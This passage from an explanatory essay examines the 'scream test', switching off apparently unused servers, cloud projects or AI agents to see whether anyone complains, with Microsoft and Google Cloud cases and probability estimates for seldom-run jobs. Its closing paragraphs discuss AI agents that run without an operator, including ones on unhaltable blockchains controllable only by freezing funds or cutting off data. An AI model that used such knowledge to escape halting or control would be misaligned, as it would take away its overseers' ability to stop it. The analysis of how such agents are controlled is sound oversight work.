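The objection is right about emergencies. In less urgent cases, it still matters whether anyone is in charge, because an operator can often correct an agent without stopping it and may notice a problem before anyone else does. D is therefore usually larger than E, and an agent that is tolerable with an operator may be too risky without one. After the suspension, an operator can repair the agent and restart it, but if there isn't one, somebody has to decide who should take it over.

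### Suspending a system to see who complains

Engineers informally call the middle step of that procedure the "scream test". They switch a machine off without destroying anything and wait for somebody to complain. They switch it back on if somebody does, and delete it if nobody has complained within a set time.

Microsoft used the test before it moved its own machines to Azure, to avoid moving machines that nobody needed. According to *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022), a repost of Microsoft's account, its staff began with servers that used no more than 2 per cent of their processor capacity around the clock. They looked up each server's recorded owner in a database, and in some cases worked with that owner to retire the server. Then they started switching servers off. Pete Apple, an engineer who helped develop the test, said they had expected to find few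 unused machines and were surprised by how many there were.

In *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*, Microsoft calls the scream test "crude" and says it no longer relies on the test, because Azure's tools now recommend which machines to downsize or switch off. Those recommendations are less disruptive than an unannounced outage, but they depend heavily on usage measurements, so they can wrongly flag a standby server as useless. The scream test has the advantage of finding dependencies that nobody measured or wrote down.

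Google Cloud has a similar waiting period. When a customer deletes a project, Melnyk and Inamov explain, Google immediately shuts down everything in it but waits 30 days before erasing the data. During that time, the customer can restore the project and recover "most but not necessarily all" of its contents, so a deletion is close to a suspension for the first month.

Melnyk and Inamov's announcement also contains the most encouraging result for detectors of neglected projects. Decathlon, a French sporting-goods retailer, deleted 775 projects with the help of Google's recommendations, and "no one complained," according to Adeline Villette, the company's cloud security officer.

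This is weak evidence that all 775 flags were right. Google chose the quotation for an announcement of its own product, and a customer whose deletions had caused an outage would be unlikely to appear there. Villette doesn't say how long Decathlon had waited for complaints, or whether it had asked the owners first. Decathlon may also have started with the easiest cases, since these were its first deletions, made after what she calls a thorough test. Two other customers, Veolia and Box, praise the tool in the same announcement but don't say how many of its flags were wrong.

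A lack of complaints can also hide a fair number of mistakes. Suppose that 15 of the 775 projects were still needed, and that each wrongly deleted project had a 10 per cent chance of prompting a complaint by the time Villette spoke. The chance of no complaints would be 21 per cent. If every mistake had prompted a complaint by then, the lack of complaints would mean that there were no mistakes. What can be concluded therefore depends on how quickly people notice a missing project, which Decathlon's figures don't measure.

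A complaint also shows only that somebody misses a system, not that it has an operator. If an administrator suspends the newsletter whose publisher has died, its readers will complain. If she then switches it back on, it will again run without an operator. A complaint from a user should start a search for someone willing to take responsibility for the system.

### The annual job in a 30-day test

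The test works badly for jobs that seldom run. Suppose that on 1 March an administrator suspends the job that archives the old year's accounts. Nobody complains that month because the job had nothing to do. She deletes it on 31 March, and the accountants discover the loss the following January.

The table shows the chance that a 30-day suspension starting on a random date includes a day when the job should have run. The last column assumes that people take two weeks to notice a missed run. That may be optimistic, since nobody noticed for some weeks in Help Net Security's example of the deleted agent.

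| The job runs | A run falls within the 30 days | A complaint arrives within the 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 100% | 100% |
| Every month | 98% | 53% |
| Every quarter | 33% | 18% |
| Every year | 8% | 4% |

For an annual job, 30 days without a complaint is almost no evidence of abandonment. If the administrator initially put the chance that the job was abandoned at 50 per cent, those 30 days should raise her estimate only to 51 per cent.

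Google's safeguards share this weakness. Its recommender checks 30 days of usage, apart from longer periods for login tokens and owners. Google Cloud's *Change risk recommendations* describes a separate warning against deleting important projects, but Google also measures importance by usage within the last 30 days. A deleted project can then be restored for another 30 days. Because these 30-day periods are all much shorter than a year, an annual job can look unused to the recommender, trigger no warning, and draw no complaint before Google erases its data.

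For service accounts, the warning covers the previous 90 days, which would catch most quarterly jobs but few annual ones. A longer restore period would help more, and storing a stopped project for a year is usually cheap compared with rebuilding it. An administrator who knows a job's schedule can do better still by having the suspension cover the next due date and the weeks after it. For the archive job, that means deleting nothing until late January.

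No reasonable waiting period makes the test suitable for a standby server. If the main server fails once in ten years on average, a 30-day suspension has less than a 1 per cent chance of coinciding with a failure. If the two do coincide, the complaint arrives during an outage, when the standby was supposed to take over. That mistake would cost much more than the $200 in the earlier example, so the administrator should ask who relies on the server, or rehearse the switch to it, instead of waiting for a complaint.

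Suspending an AI agent can also cause problems after it restarts. An agent that comes back after a month may find hundreds of unread messages and start acting on requests that people have since withdrawn. To make the test safe, an administrator would need to have the queue cleared or reviewed before restarting the agent, preferably by the operator who reclaims it.

Some agents have no administrator who could suspend them. Hu and Fangting suggest that if an agent runs on a blockchain built so that nobody can halt a program, control would have to come from the services it depends on. Companies that issue digital currencies could freeze its funds, and data providers could refuse to serve it. Freezing an agent's money resembles a reversible suspension, because the agent stops when it can't pay for its next transaction and resumes when someone tops up its wallet. But anyone can top up the wallet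 without intending to look after the agent, so a revived agent would not prove that an operator had returned.
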